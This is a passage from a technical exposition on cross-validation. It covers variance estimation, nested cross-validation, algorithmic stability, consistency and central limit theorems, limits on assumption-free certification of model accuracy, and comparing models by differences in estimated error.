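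The usual formula accounts for the $\sigma_V^2/N$ term in O'Connell and Speiser's identity but omits the effect of refitting, $(\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/N$. This does little harm if the model minimizes the same smooth loss used for scoring, because the missing terms then vanish in large samples. For the sample mean with 20 outcomes, the leave-one-out interval needs to be only about 3% wider. But in O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, the missing terms made up 45% of the variance excluding joint effects.

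Repeating cross-validation with new folds and reporting the spread of the results doesn't solve the problem either, because that spread measures only the noise from splitting the data. For the sample mean with 20 outcomes and five folds, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, while the cross-validation estimate has a standard deviation of 0.35.

In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no formula using only the held-out losses of one run can estimate the variance without bias for every data distribution. The main difficulty is that there are more unknowns than quantities we can observe. Write $R$ for the expected error at the training size used. We can compute three averages from the losses. The average squared loss has mean $c_0+R^2$, the average product of two losses in the same fold has mean $c_1+R^2$, and the average product of two losses in different folds has mean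 $c_2+R^2$. Combining these averages with the weights from the variance formula gives a quantity that has mean $\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)+R^2$. To estimate the variance we would have to subtract $R^2$, but we have no unbiased estimate of it.

An unbiased estimate of $R^2$ requires two independent estimates of $R$, which we can multiply together. Each one needs $n$ points for training and one for testing. Fuchs and colleagues use this to construct an unbiased estimator of the variance of leave-p-out, which works whenever

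$$N\ge 2n+2$$

Under the conditions needed for leave-p-out itself, such as a bounded loss, this estimator also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. K-fold cross-validation never meets the condition on $N$, because it trains on at least half of the data.

The condition limits the size of the training sets. With 100 data points, each training set can have at most 49, so the analyst gets an unbiased variance for an estimate of $R_{49}$ rather than $R_{100}$. For least squares with 20 normal features and a linear truth, $R_{49}$ is $1.71\sigma^2$ and $R_{100}$ is $1.25\sigma^2$.

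For estimates from repeated random splits, Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 to multiply the variance among the scores of $S$ splits by $1/S+(N-n)/n$. In the example with 20 outcomes and five random splits, this correction gives 0.203 on average, close to the true 0.209. O'Connell and Speiser show that the corrected value can be too high or too low when the model does not minimize the loss used for scoring.

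### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues get around the impossibility result by fitting the model many more times. Their method, *nested cross-validation*, checks how far cross-validation misses on part of the data and uses the result to set the width of the interval. With 100 data points and ten folds it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into ten random folds and set one aside.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 90 points to get an estimate $\hat R$.
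3. Fit the model to all 90 points and score it on the ten points set aside. Call the average loss $s$.
4. Record $(\hat R-s)^2$.
5. Record the variance of the ten losses divided by 10, which estimates how noisy $s$ is.
6. Do this for each of the ten folds, then repeat everything with new random folds, 200 times in all.
7. Subtract the average from step 5 from the average from step 4.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. To see why, let $R$ be the true error of the predictor fitted to the 90 points. The ten other points played no part in that fit, so $s-R$ averages zero whatever the 90 points are, and the cross term disappears when we expand the square:

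$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-s)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-R)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(s-R)^2\big]$$

Suppose nine-fold cross-validation estimates an error rate of 42%, and the predictor gets six of the ten remaining cases wrong. Step 4 gives $0.18^2=0.0324$ and step 5 gives 0.0267. The difference is 0.0057, and its square root is a typical error of 7.5 percentage points. A single difference is very unreliable and can be negative, so the method averages many of them.

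The estimate is exactly unbiased for nine-fold cross-validation on 90 points. Bates and colleagues multiply it by 0.9 to adapt it to 100 points, which is only approximately right. They also keep the resulting standard error between 1 and $\sqrt{10}$ times its usual value. They then shift the centre of the interval to correct for the smaller training sets, assuming that the expected error has the form $a+b/n$.

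The resulting interval is for the error of the fitted predictor, although cross-validation estimates the model's expected error better. Bates and colleagues chose the fitted predictor's error because the identity above works for it, and they did not know how to get a similar estimate for the expected error. In their experiments, the intervals covered both quantities about equally often.

The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the error of the fitted predictor. The hold-out intervals come from testing on 20% of the data and then refitting on all of it.

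| Data | Usual interval | Nested | Hold-out | Width of nested relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 points, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 points, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 |
| Lasso, 50 points, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 22% | 1.27 |
| Lasso, 100 points, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of 50 communities | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.82 |
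| Crime rates of 100 communities | 17% | 9% | 25% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats from radar data, 100 points | 12% | 9% | 19% | 1.52 |

The miss rate of nested cross-validation intervals is closer to the intended 10% in every row. It is sometimes below 10%, but with only 50 data points it is still too high. The hold-out intervals are around twice as wide as the usual ones and still miss too often, especially on the real data, where the test sets have just 10 or 20 points.

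The usual intervals improve with more data per feature. For least squares with 20 features, they had poor coverage until there were about 400 observations. With ten observations per feature, they missed about 15% of the time. If the number of features stays fixed as the number of observations grows, central limit theorems imply that the usual intervals eventually become correct.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is the number of fits it requires. Each division of the data into $K$ folds needs one fit with each single fold left out and one with each pair left out, or $K(K+1)/2$ fits in total. With 200 repetitions, that is 3,000 fits for five folds and 11,000 for ten. The sparse logistic regression took about ten seconds on a personal computer, but for a model that takes an hour to train, 11,000 fits would take more than a year.

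*Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* reduces this to a single fit for some models. It applies when the fitted values are a fixed matrix $H$ times the outcomes, as in ridge regression and smoothing splines. For such models a known identity gives the errors we would get if we left out a set of points $I$ and refitted:

$$y_I-\hat y_I^{(-I)}=(1-H_{II})^{-1}(y_I-\hat y_I)$$

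Here $\hat y_I$ are the ordinary fitted values, $\hat y_I^{(-I)}$ are the predictions from a fit without $I$, $H_{II}$ is the block of $H$ with rows and columns in $I$, and 1 is the identity matrix. For the sample mean, every entry of $H$ is $1/N$, so leaving out one point multiplies its residual by $N/(N-1)$, the factor we found earlier by direct calculation. Applying this formula to each fold and each pair of folds gives everything required for nested cross-validation.

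The matrix calculations take time, so the shortcut isn't always faster. With 100 data points and 20 coefficients, refitting takes fewer operations than the shortcut for five folds but more for ten, by the paper's count. The savings are largest when the number of folds grows with the data. The shortcut works only for squared error and can't be used for the lasso or logistic regression. In the experiment with 90 observations and 1,000 features, where the usual intervals failed badly, the analyst would still have to run all the fits.

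## Consistency, stability and what cannot be done without assumptions

A cross-validation estimate from 100 data points can be far off. Whether it becomes accurate with enough data depends on the model. It also depends on which number the estimate is supposed to approach, because a model's expected error changes as the data grow.

### A target that moves with the data

Here, the estimate $\hat R$ is pointwise consistent if, in every world, once $N$ is large enough, it is very likely to be close to $R_N(M,\theta)$, the expected error at the full sample size. Both the estimate and the expected error change with $N$.

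K-fold cross-validation trains on $N-N/K$ points, so it is consistent only if its estimate approaches the expected error at that smaller size and the learning curve becomes flat between that size and $N$. With a fixed number of features, the curve usually flattens. For least squares with 20 features and 10,000 points, five-fold cross-validation trains on 8,000 points, and the expected errors at the two sizes differ by $0.0005\sigma^2$.

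The gap can persist if the analyst adds features as the data grow. Suppose the analyst always uses half as many features as data points. If the features are normal and the truth is linear, the expected error of a model trained on all $N$ points is about $2\sigma^2$, while five-fold cross-validation gives about $2.67\sigma^2$ on average, however large $N$ is. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't have this problem.

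Consistency also guarantees little when the learning curve is nearly flat. With 10,000 outcomes and $\sigma=1$, the sample-mean model's expected error is 1.0001. The leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of 0.014, so it can't detect the 0.0001 that more training data could remove.

### Stability

Most proofs that cross-validation is consistent assume *algorithmic stability*, which means that changing one training point changes the fitted predictor's loss only slightly. Luo and Barber measure it by leaving out training point $j$:

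$$\beta_q(M,\theta,n)=\max_j\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big|\ell(\hat f_n(X_{n+1}),Y_{n+1})-\ell(\hat f_n^{-j}(X_{n+1}),Y_{n+1})\big|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $\hat f_n^{-j}$ is the predictor that the same model, with the same random seed, produces when fitted without point $j$. A small $\beta_q$ means high stability. With $q=1$, $\beta_q$ is the average change in loss on a new data point. With $q=2$, it is the root mean square change, which gives more weight to rare but large changes.

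We can work out $\beta_q$ for some of the simple models. The table gives values for $n=100$:

| Model and world | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | How $\beta_2$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, squared loss, normal outcomes, $\sigma=1$ | 0.013 | 0.02 | As $1/n$ |
| Nearest neighbour, 0–1 loss | At most 0.01 | At most 0.1 | At least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Majority rule, fair coin | 0.04 | 0.2 | As $1/n^{1/4}$ |
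| Majority rule, 70% heads | 0.0000065 | 0.0026 | Exponentially |

The nearest-neighbour bound holds because leaving out a point affects only the new cases that had it as their nearest neighbour, on average one in $n$. For the majority rule, leaving out a flip matters only if the sample is tied or nearly tied. This happens often with a fair coin and almost never with a strongly biased one, so a model's stability can depend on the distribution that generates the data.

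Stability also depends on the sample size. Least squares with 20 normal features has an expected error of $21\sigma^2$ when trained on 22 examples and an infinite expected error when trained on 21. Leaving out one of the 22 examples therefore changes the loss by an infinite amount on average.

Luo and Barber list several methods known to be stable, including nearest neighbours, ridge regression and any model that averages its predictions over many resampled versions of the data. Lei adds *stochastic gradient descent*, which processes the training points one at a time and adjusts the coefficients a little after each. If the size of the adjustment at step $t$ falls as $t^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, then replacing one training point changes the final coefficients by at most a constant times $n^{-a}$. The change is small because later steps shrink the effect of early points, and the steps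 for late points are themselves small.

The proof requires the objective to curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, which the ridge penalty ensures. Lei calls this assumption unrealistic for deep neural networks, though it may hold close to a solution.

### From stability to consistency

Lei gives a short theorem, based on work by Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002, that turns stability into a bound on the error of leave-one-out. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and the model ignores the order of the data, then

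$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\hat R-R(\hat f_N,\theta))^2\big]\le\frac{B^2}{N}+6B\,\beta_1(M,\theta,N)$$

The target is the error of the predictor fitted to all the data. To prove the bound, we expand the square into averages of products of two losses. Because the data are IID, we can relabel the points without changing these averages. After relabelling, the products differ only in one or two training points, so stability limits the difference between them.

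For a classifier that takes a vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours, $\beta_1$ is at most $k/N$, so the mean squared error is at most $(6k+1)/N$. With $k=1$ and 10,000 points, the root-mean-square error of leave-one-out is at most 2.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution of the data. For the majority rule on a fair coin, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, and so does the actual mean squared error, as we saw when comparing numbers of folds. Leave-one-out is still consistent in that case, but it converges slowly.

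A stronger form of stability gives a guarantee for the model's expected error. Suppose that replacing one training point never changes the loss by more than $\epsilon$, whatever the data. Then for any $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\theta\big(|\hat R-R_{N-1}(M,\theta)|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{N(B/N+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

For the sample mean with outcomes in an interval of length 1, $B=1$ and $\epsilon$ is about $2/N$. The general theorem then requires about 6,640 outcomes for an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability. The calculation specific to this model required only 2,010, but the theorem also covers many other models.

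Worst-case stability of this kind is rare. With normal outcomes and squared loss, there is no limit to how much one point can change the loss. Lei extends the result to such cases by requiring only that large changes be very unlikely.

### What the central limit theorems are about

A central limit theorem for cross-validation gives the approximate distribution of the estimate in large samples, which is what we need for error bars. There are two kinds, with different targets. One target is $R_n(M,\theta)$ at the training size $n=N-N/K$. The other is the average error of the $K$ predictors that the analyst actually fitted:

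$$\bar R=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R(\hat f^{(k)},\theta)$$

Unlike $R_n$, this average changes from one data set to the next. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem for $\bar R$, which they call the k-fold test error, in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. The theorem also covers leave-one-out. Lei reports that Austern and Zhou (2020) proved theorems for both targets in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*.

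Li (2023), in *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation*, keeps $K$ fixed and proves that the estimate is approximately normally distributed and approaches the "expected out-of-sample error" at the $\sqrt n$ rate. That phrase most naturally means $R_n$, and Lin reads it this way.

Lei's monograph simplifies the proofs and weakens some of their assumptions. For $\bar R$ the main condition is

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma_V}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\ell(\hat f_n)-\ell(\hat f_n'))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\to0$$

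where $\ell(\hat f_n)$ and $\ell(\hat f_n')$ are the losses on the same new data point before and after we replace one training point. As before, $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of a point's validation influence, the average loss on that point over all training sets.

The proof starts by subtracting from each held-out loss the true error of the predictor that produced it. The difference is the sum of a part that depends only on the test point and a remainder that also depends on the training set. Stability makes each remainder small. Two remainders in the same fold are uncorrelated because they share a predictor and their test points are independent. Remainders in different folds can be correlated, but only to the extent that each test point affects the other's predictor, which stability also limits. The sum of the remainders therefore becomes negligible, and $\hat R-\bar R$ behaves like an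 average of $N$ independent terms, with variance $\sigma_V^2/N$.

The usual error bars estimate this variance, so in large samples they are right for $\bar R$. For $R_n$ the variance is $(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/N$, where the extra terms are again the effect of refitting. Lei's theorem for $R_n$ also requires that replacing one training point change the predictor's true error by an amount that hardly depends on any other single training point.

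The two targets coincide for practical purposes if

$$\frac{n}{\sigma_V}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(R(\hat f_n,\theta)-R(\hat f_n',\theta))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\to0$$

Replacing one training point must change the predictor's true error by much less than $1/n$. The sample mean satisfies this under squared loss. Replacing one of $n$ outcomes moves the prediction by about $1/n$. The true error changes by only about $1/n^{3/2}$, because the prediction is already close to the best one, where the error curve is flat. Lei expects something similar for other models that minimize the loss used for scoring.

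A model that predicts half the sample mean does not satisfy the condition. Suppose the outcomes are normal with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=1$. The prediction is about 0.5, where the error curve is steep. In large samples, the estimate has a variance of $3/N$ around $\bar R$ but only $2.25/N$ around $R_n$. With 400 outcomes, the usual standard error is about 0.087, which is right for the error of the predictors that the analyst fitted ($\bar R$) but 15% too large for the error of the model ($R_n$).

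The variance is smaller around $R_n$ because a high outcome has two opposite effects. It increases the estimate when we test on it, but it also pulls the prediction up towards $\mu$, which improves the other predictions. Lei thinks it more plausible that the two effects usually go in the same direction, which would make the usual error bars too narrow for $R_n$.

Lei sees no clear way, in general, to estimate the variance around $R_n$ from the same data alone, and suggests holding out about $\sqrt N$ points. With 10,000 points, the analyst holds out 100 and swaps each in turn for one of the other 9,900. After each swap, the analyst reruns cross-validation and records how much the estimate changes. Half the average squared change, multiplied by the number of points used for cross-validation, estimates the variance. Li derives another variance estimate, which is consistent for the models in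 that analysis when the number of folds is fixed.

### Lin's claim about the square-root rate

Lin writes that K-fold cross-validation with fixed $K$ is pointwise consistent at the $\sqrt n$ rate for many kinds of model, including polynomials and neural networks. Lin cites these three works, among others, and refers to Li's paper for a list of the models.

The theorem of Bayle and colleagues can't support this claim by itself, because Lin's estimand is expected predictive accuracy and theirs is $\bar R$. Going from one to the other requires the fitted predictors' errors to stay within about $1/\sqrt n$ of their mean. This holds if replacing one training point changes the predictor's true error by at most about $1/n$. The results of Austern and Zhou and of Li come closer to what Lin needs.

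Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80% of the data, so if the learning curve has the form $a+b\,n^{-c}$, its estimate is too high on average by $(0.8^{-c}-1)\,b\,N^{-c}$. For $c$ below 1/2, this bias shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose $b=1$, $c=0.3$ and the losses have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 points, the bias is 0.004 and the standard error about 0.01. With 100 million points, the bias is 0.0003 and the standard error 0.0001. The estimate still converges to $R_N$, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. It can converge at the $1/\sqrt N$ rate only as an estimate of $R_{0.8N}$.

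Holding $K$ constant also matters. For the majority rule on a fair coin, cross-validation converges at the $\sqrt n$ rate with five folds but not with leave-one-out, where $K = n$.

Randomness in training causes a different problem. Suppose training a network fails for 10% of random seeds, whatever the data, and that failed networks misclassify 50% of new cases while the others misclassify 10%. The expected error is 14%. Even with unlimited data, five-fold cross-validation with one seed per fold estimates the error as 10% in 59% of runs, 18% in 33%, and more than 18% in the rest, so it is always at least 4 points off. Using more seeds helps, and the average over 200 seeds has a standard deviation of less than 1 point.

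I would therefore accept Lin's claim for models with a fixed number of coefficients and a single best fit, provided the fitting procedure is deterministic and minimizes a smooth loss, the data are IID, and extreme losses are rare enough. Linear and logistic regression usually qualify. For large neural networks, I would treat the claim as a hypothesis about how they train. Lei's stability results for gradient descent cover them only under a convexity assumption that Lei considers unrealistic, and we have already seen language networks that sometimes fail to learn the task.

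Even where the claim holds, it gives only pointwise consistency.

### Certifying a model without assumptions

An analyst might prefer a guarantee that assumes only that the data are IID. Luo and Barber asked how much data this would take. In their set-up, the analyst uses a test to certify that a model's expected error $R_n(M,\theta)$ is below some threshold $\tau$. The test's false-alarm rate, the probability that it certifies a model whose expected error is $\tau$ or more, must be at most $\alpha$ for every model and every world. Its *power* is the probability that it certifies a model whose expected error is below $\tau$.

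In a *black-box test*, the analyst can run the model but can't read its code. The analyst may train it on any data set, real or invented, examine the resulting predictor, and use what they find to design the next data set. Computing time is unlimited, but the number of runs must be finite. Cross-validation is one such test. Finding the largest loss that any single added training point could cause is not allowed, because it would take infinitely many runs.

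If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error on prices, the power is never above $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test is no better at certifying a good model than ignoring the data and certifying at random 5% of the time.

If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, the power is at most

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tilde\tau-R_n(M,\theta)}{R^{\max}-\tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n},\qquad\tilde\tau=\tau\Big(1+\frac{1/\alpha-1}{N}\Big)$$

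or 1 if this is larger. Here $R^{\max}$ is the highest error that any prediction rule could have in world $\theta$, and the bound requires it to be above $\tilde\tau$. For large $N$, $\tilde\tau$ is practically equal to $\tau$. Both theorems assume that there are infinitely many possible data points, as there are if the area of a house can be any positive number. Otherwise an analyst with unlimited computing time could try out every training set.

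Take a model that never errs, in a world where the right answer is always yes or no and depends only on the input, so that $R^{\max}=1$. The analyst wants to certify an error below 10% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The bound is then about $0.05/0.9^{N/n}$:

| Data points per training example, $N/n$ | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 41% |
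| 27 | 86% |

For 80% power, $N$ must be at least 26.3 times $n$. A simple test comes close to this bound. The analyst splits the data into separate batches of $n+1$ points, trains on $n$ points in each batch and tests on the remaining point. The results are independent, and each is an error with probability $R_n(M,\theta)$, so the number of errors has a binomial distribution.

With 27 batches, a model with a true error of exactly 10% has a 5.8% chance of making no errors. This is slightly above the 5% limit, so the test uses a random draw to certify only 86% of perfect records. Its power for a model that never errs is therefore 86%, compared with 77% for 26 batches. With 29 or more batches, the analyst can certify every perfect record.

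For a model trained on 1,000 examples, 27 batches require 27,027 data points. If the analyst has only 1,000 points in total, the largest training size with 27 batches is 36, and a model trained on 36 examples will usually predict worse. Certifying one fitted predictor is much easier because it takes 29 further data points rather than the 29 data sets needed for the model. If the predictor gets all 29 new cases right, its error is below 10% by the same standard.

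The gap between the batch test and the limit depends on how well the model predicts. For a true error of 5%, the theorem rules out 80% power with fewer than about $51n$ data points, but by my calculation the batch test needs about 180 batches. There may be a test that needs less data than the batch test.

### Why the limit holds

Luo and Barber prove these limits by constructing a second model that the analyst can't tell apart from the first. Suppose one sale in 10,000 has a typing error that adds several zeros to the area, and one such record in the training set ruins the fit. With about 1,000 training examples, roughly 10% of training sets contain such a record. If the model always errs after a ruined fit and never errs otherwise, its expected error is about 10%, and the test may certify it at most 5% of the time.

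With probability $0.9^{N/n}$, the analyst's $N$ data points do not include the bad record, and everything looks the same as with a model that never errs. A test that certifies the perfect model with power $p$ therefore certifies the fragile one with probability at least $0.9^{N/n}\,p$. The probability of certifying the fragile model must be at most 0.05, so $p$ is at most $0.05/0.9^{N/n}$, the bound in the table.

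Invented data don't help, because infinitely many records could ruin the fit and a finite number of runs can try only finitely many of them. If the loss is unbounded, a bad record can be arbitrarily rare and still do enough damage to bring the average up to $\tau$. So for any $N$, the record can be rare enough that the analyst almost never sees it.

Cross-validation does not protect against this. With 1,250 points, five-fold cross-validation trains on 1,000 at a time. About 88% of such samples don't contain the bad record, and in those the estimated error and its usual standard error are both zero, even though the model's expected error is 10%.

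Cross-validation can still be consistent for this model. The bad record has a fixed probability, so with a million sales it will turn up about 100 times, nearly every fit will fail, and the estimate will reflect this. But an analyst with 1,250 sales doesn't know whether they need a million. The limit applies to guarantees that hold at a single sample size for every data distribution, which pointwise consistency doesn't provide.

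### When stability helps

To exclude fragile models, Luo and Barber relaxed the requirement by assuming stability. The false-alarm rate then has to be controlled only for models with $\beta_q$ below some limit, where $q$ is 1 or 2. The bound on the power is unchanged if this limit is $2B/n^{1/q}$ or higher.

The fragile model counts as stable at this level. Leaving out a training point changes the predictor only if that point is the only bad record in the training set, which happens with probability about $0.095/n$. So $\beta_1$ is about $0.095/n$, and $\beta_2$ is about $0.31/\sqrt n$.

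The situation changes if $\beta_1$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, or $\beta_2$ faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For models without randomness, Luo and Barber prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big|R(\hat f_n,\theta)-R_n(M,\theta)\big|\le2n\beta_1,\qquad\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(R(\hat f_n,\theta)-R_n(M,\theta))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\le\sqrt n\,\beta_2$$

At this level of stability, nearly every fitted predictor is about as accurate as the average one. The analyst can train a single predictor, score it on a modest number of held-out points and use the result as an estimate of the model's expected accuracy. This is easy only because estimating expected accuracy is almost the same here as estimating the accuracy of one predictor.

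In the example with the bad record, 90% of the predictors are perfect and 10% are always wrong. Their error rates differ from the expected 10% by 0.18 on average, and the first bound gives 0.19, so it is nearly exact here.

The condition in Lei's central limit theorems falls on the side of this threshold where the impossibility results don't apply, so there is no contradiction. Bayle and colleagues require less, limiting only how much one training point changes the difference between the loss and the predictor's true error. The true errors may then differ widely between predictors, which isn't a problem when the target is $\bar R$.

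The analyst can't easily check by experiment whether a model is stable enough. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2023), which Luo and Barber cite, proved a similar limit for tests of stability itself. Suppose a model ignores its training data, so that $\beta_1=0$, and the analyst wants to certify that $\beta_1$ is below $0.09/n$. As before, they have to rule out a version of the model that one rare bad record would ruin, and for 80% power this takes about 26 times as much data as the training set contains.

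### If the analyst knows how the model works

An obvious objection to these theorems is that they require the test to be valid for every model, including ones nobody would build, although the analyst usually knows which model they are using. Luo and Barber acknowledge this and say that estimating the expected error of a simple method such as nearest neighbours is fairly straightforward even if the distribution is unknown.

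A nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts house type from area alone copies the type of the training house closest in area. Leaving out one training house can change predictions only for areas between those of the next smaller and next larger training houses. For any continuous distribution of areas, the squared probability that a new house's area falls in that interval is on average at most $6/n^2$. The Efron-Stein inequality then limits the variance of the fitted classifier's error to at most $6/n$.

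With 100,000 training houses and 10,000 held-out ones, the held-out score has a standard deviation of at most 0.0092 around the model's expected error. We can then use a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality to conclude that the expected error is below 10% whenever the score is below 5.9%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in every such world. This test uses 110,000 data points, whereas a black-box test would need at least 2.6 million for 80% power, even if the model never erred.

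The general bounds on $\beta_q$ for this classifier, $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, are too large to put it on the easy side of Luo and Barber's threshold. Its accuracy is easy to estimate because we know that each training house affects only a small neighbourhood. The fragile model is just as stable by their measure, but a single record can ruin all its predictions.

Knowing the model is not enough to estimate its expected accuracy if the loss is unbounded. Even when the model is as simple as the sample mean, outcomes as large as 10,000 that occur once in a million add about 100 to the expected squared error, and 99.9% of samples of 1,000 don't contain one. The analyst has to assume a limit on the outcomes or cap the loss.

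Reading a large neural network's code reveals how it is trained, but not how much one training example can affect the result. Luo and Barber leave open whether some mild assumption other than stability would allow a powerful test of such a model without requiring many times more data than it trains on.

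## From estimated accuracy to a choice between models

To choose between two models, an analyst needs to know which one predicts better, but not how well either predicts. This is an objection to the first step of Lin's argument, that choosing among models requires knowing how well each would predict. The objection matters in practice because a difference in accuracy can be much easier to estimate than the accuracies themselves.

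Suppose we have 100 normal outcomes with $\mu=0.3$ and $\sigma=1$, and use leave-one-out to compare always predicting 0 with predicting the sample mean:

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Error when always predicting 0 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Error when predicting the sample mean | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Each estimate alone is too noisy to show a difference of 0.08. If we scored the two models on separate samples of 100, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the better model would have the lower estimated error only about 65% of the time. If we score them on the same sample, it does 94% of the time. An outcome of 3 adds 9 to the total squared error of one model and about 7.3 to that of the other, so a sample with many extreme outcomes raises both estimates. The two estimates have a correlation of 0.92, so subtracting one from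 the other removes most of their noise.

### Noise that cancels

Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, shows how general this is for squared error. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the noise in outcome $i$, the part that even the best possible prediction would miss. Let $d_i$ be the distance from the held-out prediction to that best prediction. The held-out error is $\varepsilon_i+d_i$, so the cross-validation estimate is

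$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_i^2+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_id_i+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nd_i^2$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second averages to zero, because the noise in a held-out outcome is unrelated to a predictor fitted without that outcome. The third is the model's excess error, which the analyst wants to compare across models.

Wager considers models whose typical distance from the best prediction shrinks as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2. This is slower than the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients. The random variation in the first term is of order $N^{-1/2}$, while the second and third terms are of order $N^{-1/2-\gamma}$ and $N^{-2\gamma}$. With a million data points and $\gamma=1/3$, these are 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

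In large samples, the cross-validation estimate behaves as if the model were perfect. Its distribution is approximately normal around the unavoidable error, with the same variance for every model. Someone who knew the unavoidable error would get closer to each model's true error by reporting that number than by running cross-validation. In the example, they would be off by about 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

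The second result is that cross-validation still picks the better of two models with probability tending to 1 if one model's excess error shrinks faster than the other's, or at the same rate but with a clearly smaller constant. This works because the first term, which both models share, cancels in the comparison, and the remaining noise is small compared with the difference in excess error. Wager notes that this result is implicit in a proof Yang published in 2007.

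Wager also simulated 1,600 observations with 10 features, two of which affected the outcome, and noise with variance 1. He compared a regression forest with gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Over 1,000 runs the forests were noticeably more accurate, yet the histograms of the two sets of cross-validation estimates looked nearly identical. The noise in the outcomes alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.035. But the difference between the two estimates within a run consistently favoured the forest.

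### The difference as an estimand

These results change what the analyst should estimate, but they don't refute the estimation view. The difference $R_n(A,\theta)-R_n(B,\theta)$ between models $A$ and $B$ also has a definite but unknown value in each world, and subtracting two unbiased estimates gives an unbiased estimate of it. Lin's first step only has to be weakened to the claim that the analyst needs to know how the models' accuracies compare.

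Lin's hierarchy of standards applies less well to comparing models. In Wager's setting, both models approach the best possible prediction, so the difference between them tends to zero. An estimator that ignores the data and always reports "no difference" is therefore consistent but useless for choosing between them. A suitable standard for comparisons must require the estimate's error to become small relative to the difference, as Wager's second result does.

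The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose two classifiers get the same 90 of 1,000 test cases wrong, the first alone gets another 10 wrong, and the second alone another 25. Their error rates are 10% and 11.5%, each with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The difference of 1.5 points is more conclusive than those standard errors suggest. Its own standard error is 0.6 points, because it depends only on the 35 cases that exactly one classifier gets wrong. McNemar's test, which statisticians recommend for such comparisons, uses only these 35 cases.

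Some decisions require an estimate of a model's own accuracy, not just a comparison with another model. Wager gives the example of a company deciding whether a forecasting tool's predictions are worth its price. Similarly, a hospital may reject two diagnostic rules if neither is accurate enough.

Even a difference in accuracy can be an imprecise way to compare simple models. In the example with 100 outcomes, the estimated difference is on average 1.3 standard errors from zero, while the sample mean is on average 3 standard errors from zero. The blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* makes this point about small effects, and attributes the lost precision to not trusting any model. Looking at the parameter directly is more informative, but only if the model that defines the parameter is adequate.

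### When the comparison is less stable than the models

In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove that two models can each be stable while the comparison between them is not. The usual error bars may then be right for each model's error but wrong for the difference between their errors.

Their measure compares two quantities. Replace one of $n$ training points, and let $\gamma_n$ be the mean squared change in the loss on a new data point, after subtracting the predictor's true error. Let $\sigma_V^2$ again be the variance of a point's validation influence, its loss averaged over training sets. For a comparison, both quantities refer to the difference between the two models' losses. The relative instability is

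$$r_n=\frac{n\,\gamma_n}{\sigma_V^2}$$

If $r_n$ tends to zero, the usual error bars are right in large samples for the average error of the fitted predictors. With a single model, $\sigma_V^2$ normally settles at a positive value because the outcomes are noisy. When two similar models are compared, this noise cancels and $\sigma_V^2$ tends to zero, so $\gamma_n$ has to shrink much faster for $r_n$ to tend to zero.

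The main example is *soft-thresholding*, a close relative of the lasso. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty, and sets the coefficient to zero if it would cross. The comparison is between a penalty of about $\sqrt n$ and one that is larger by 1:

| What the analyst assesses | $\gamma_n$ | $\sigma_V^2$ | $r_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | $1/n^2$ | Constant | $1/n$ |
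| Two soft-thresholding fits | At least $1/n^{2.5}$ | $1/n^2$ | At least $\sqrt n$ |
| Two ridge regressions | $1/n^4$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

The first two rows are theorems, and the third comes from simulations. For the lasso, Bayle and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt n$ lower bound for comparisons and prove that $r_n$ tends to zero for a single fit.

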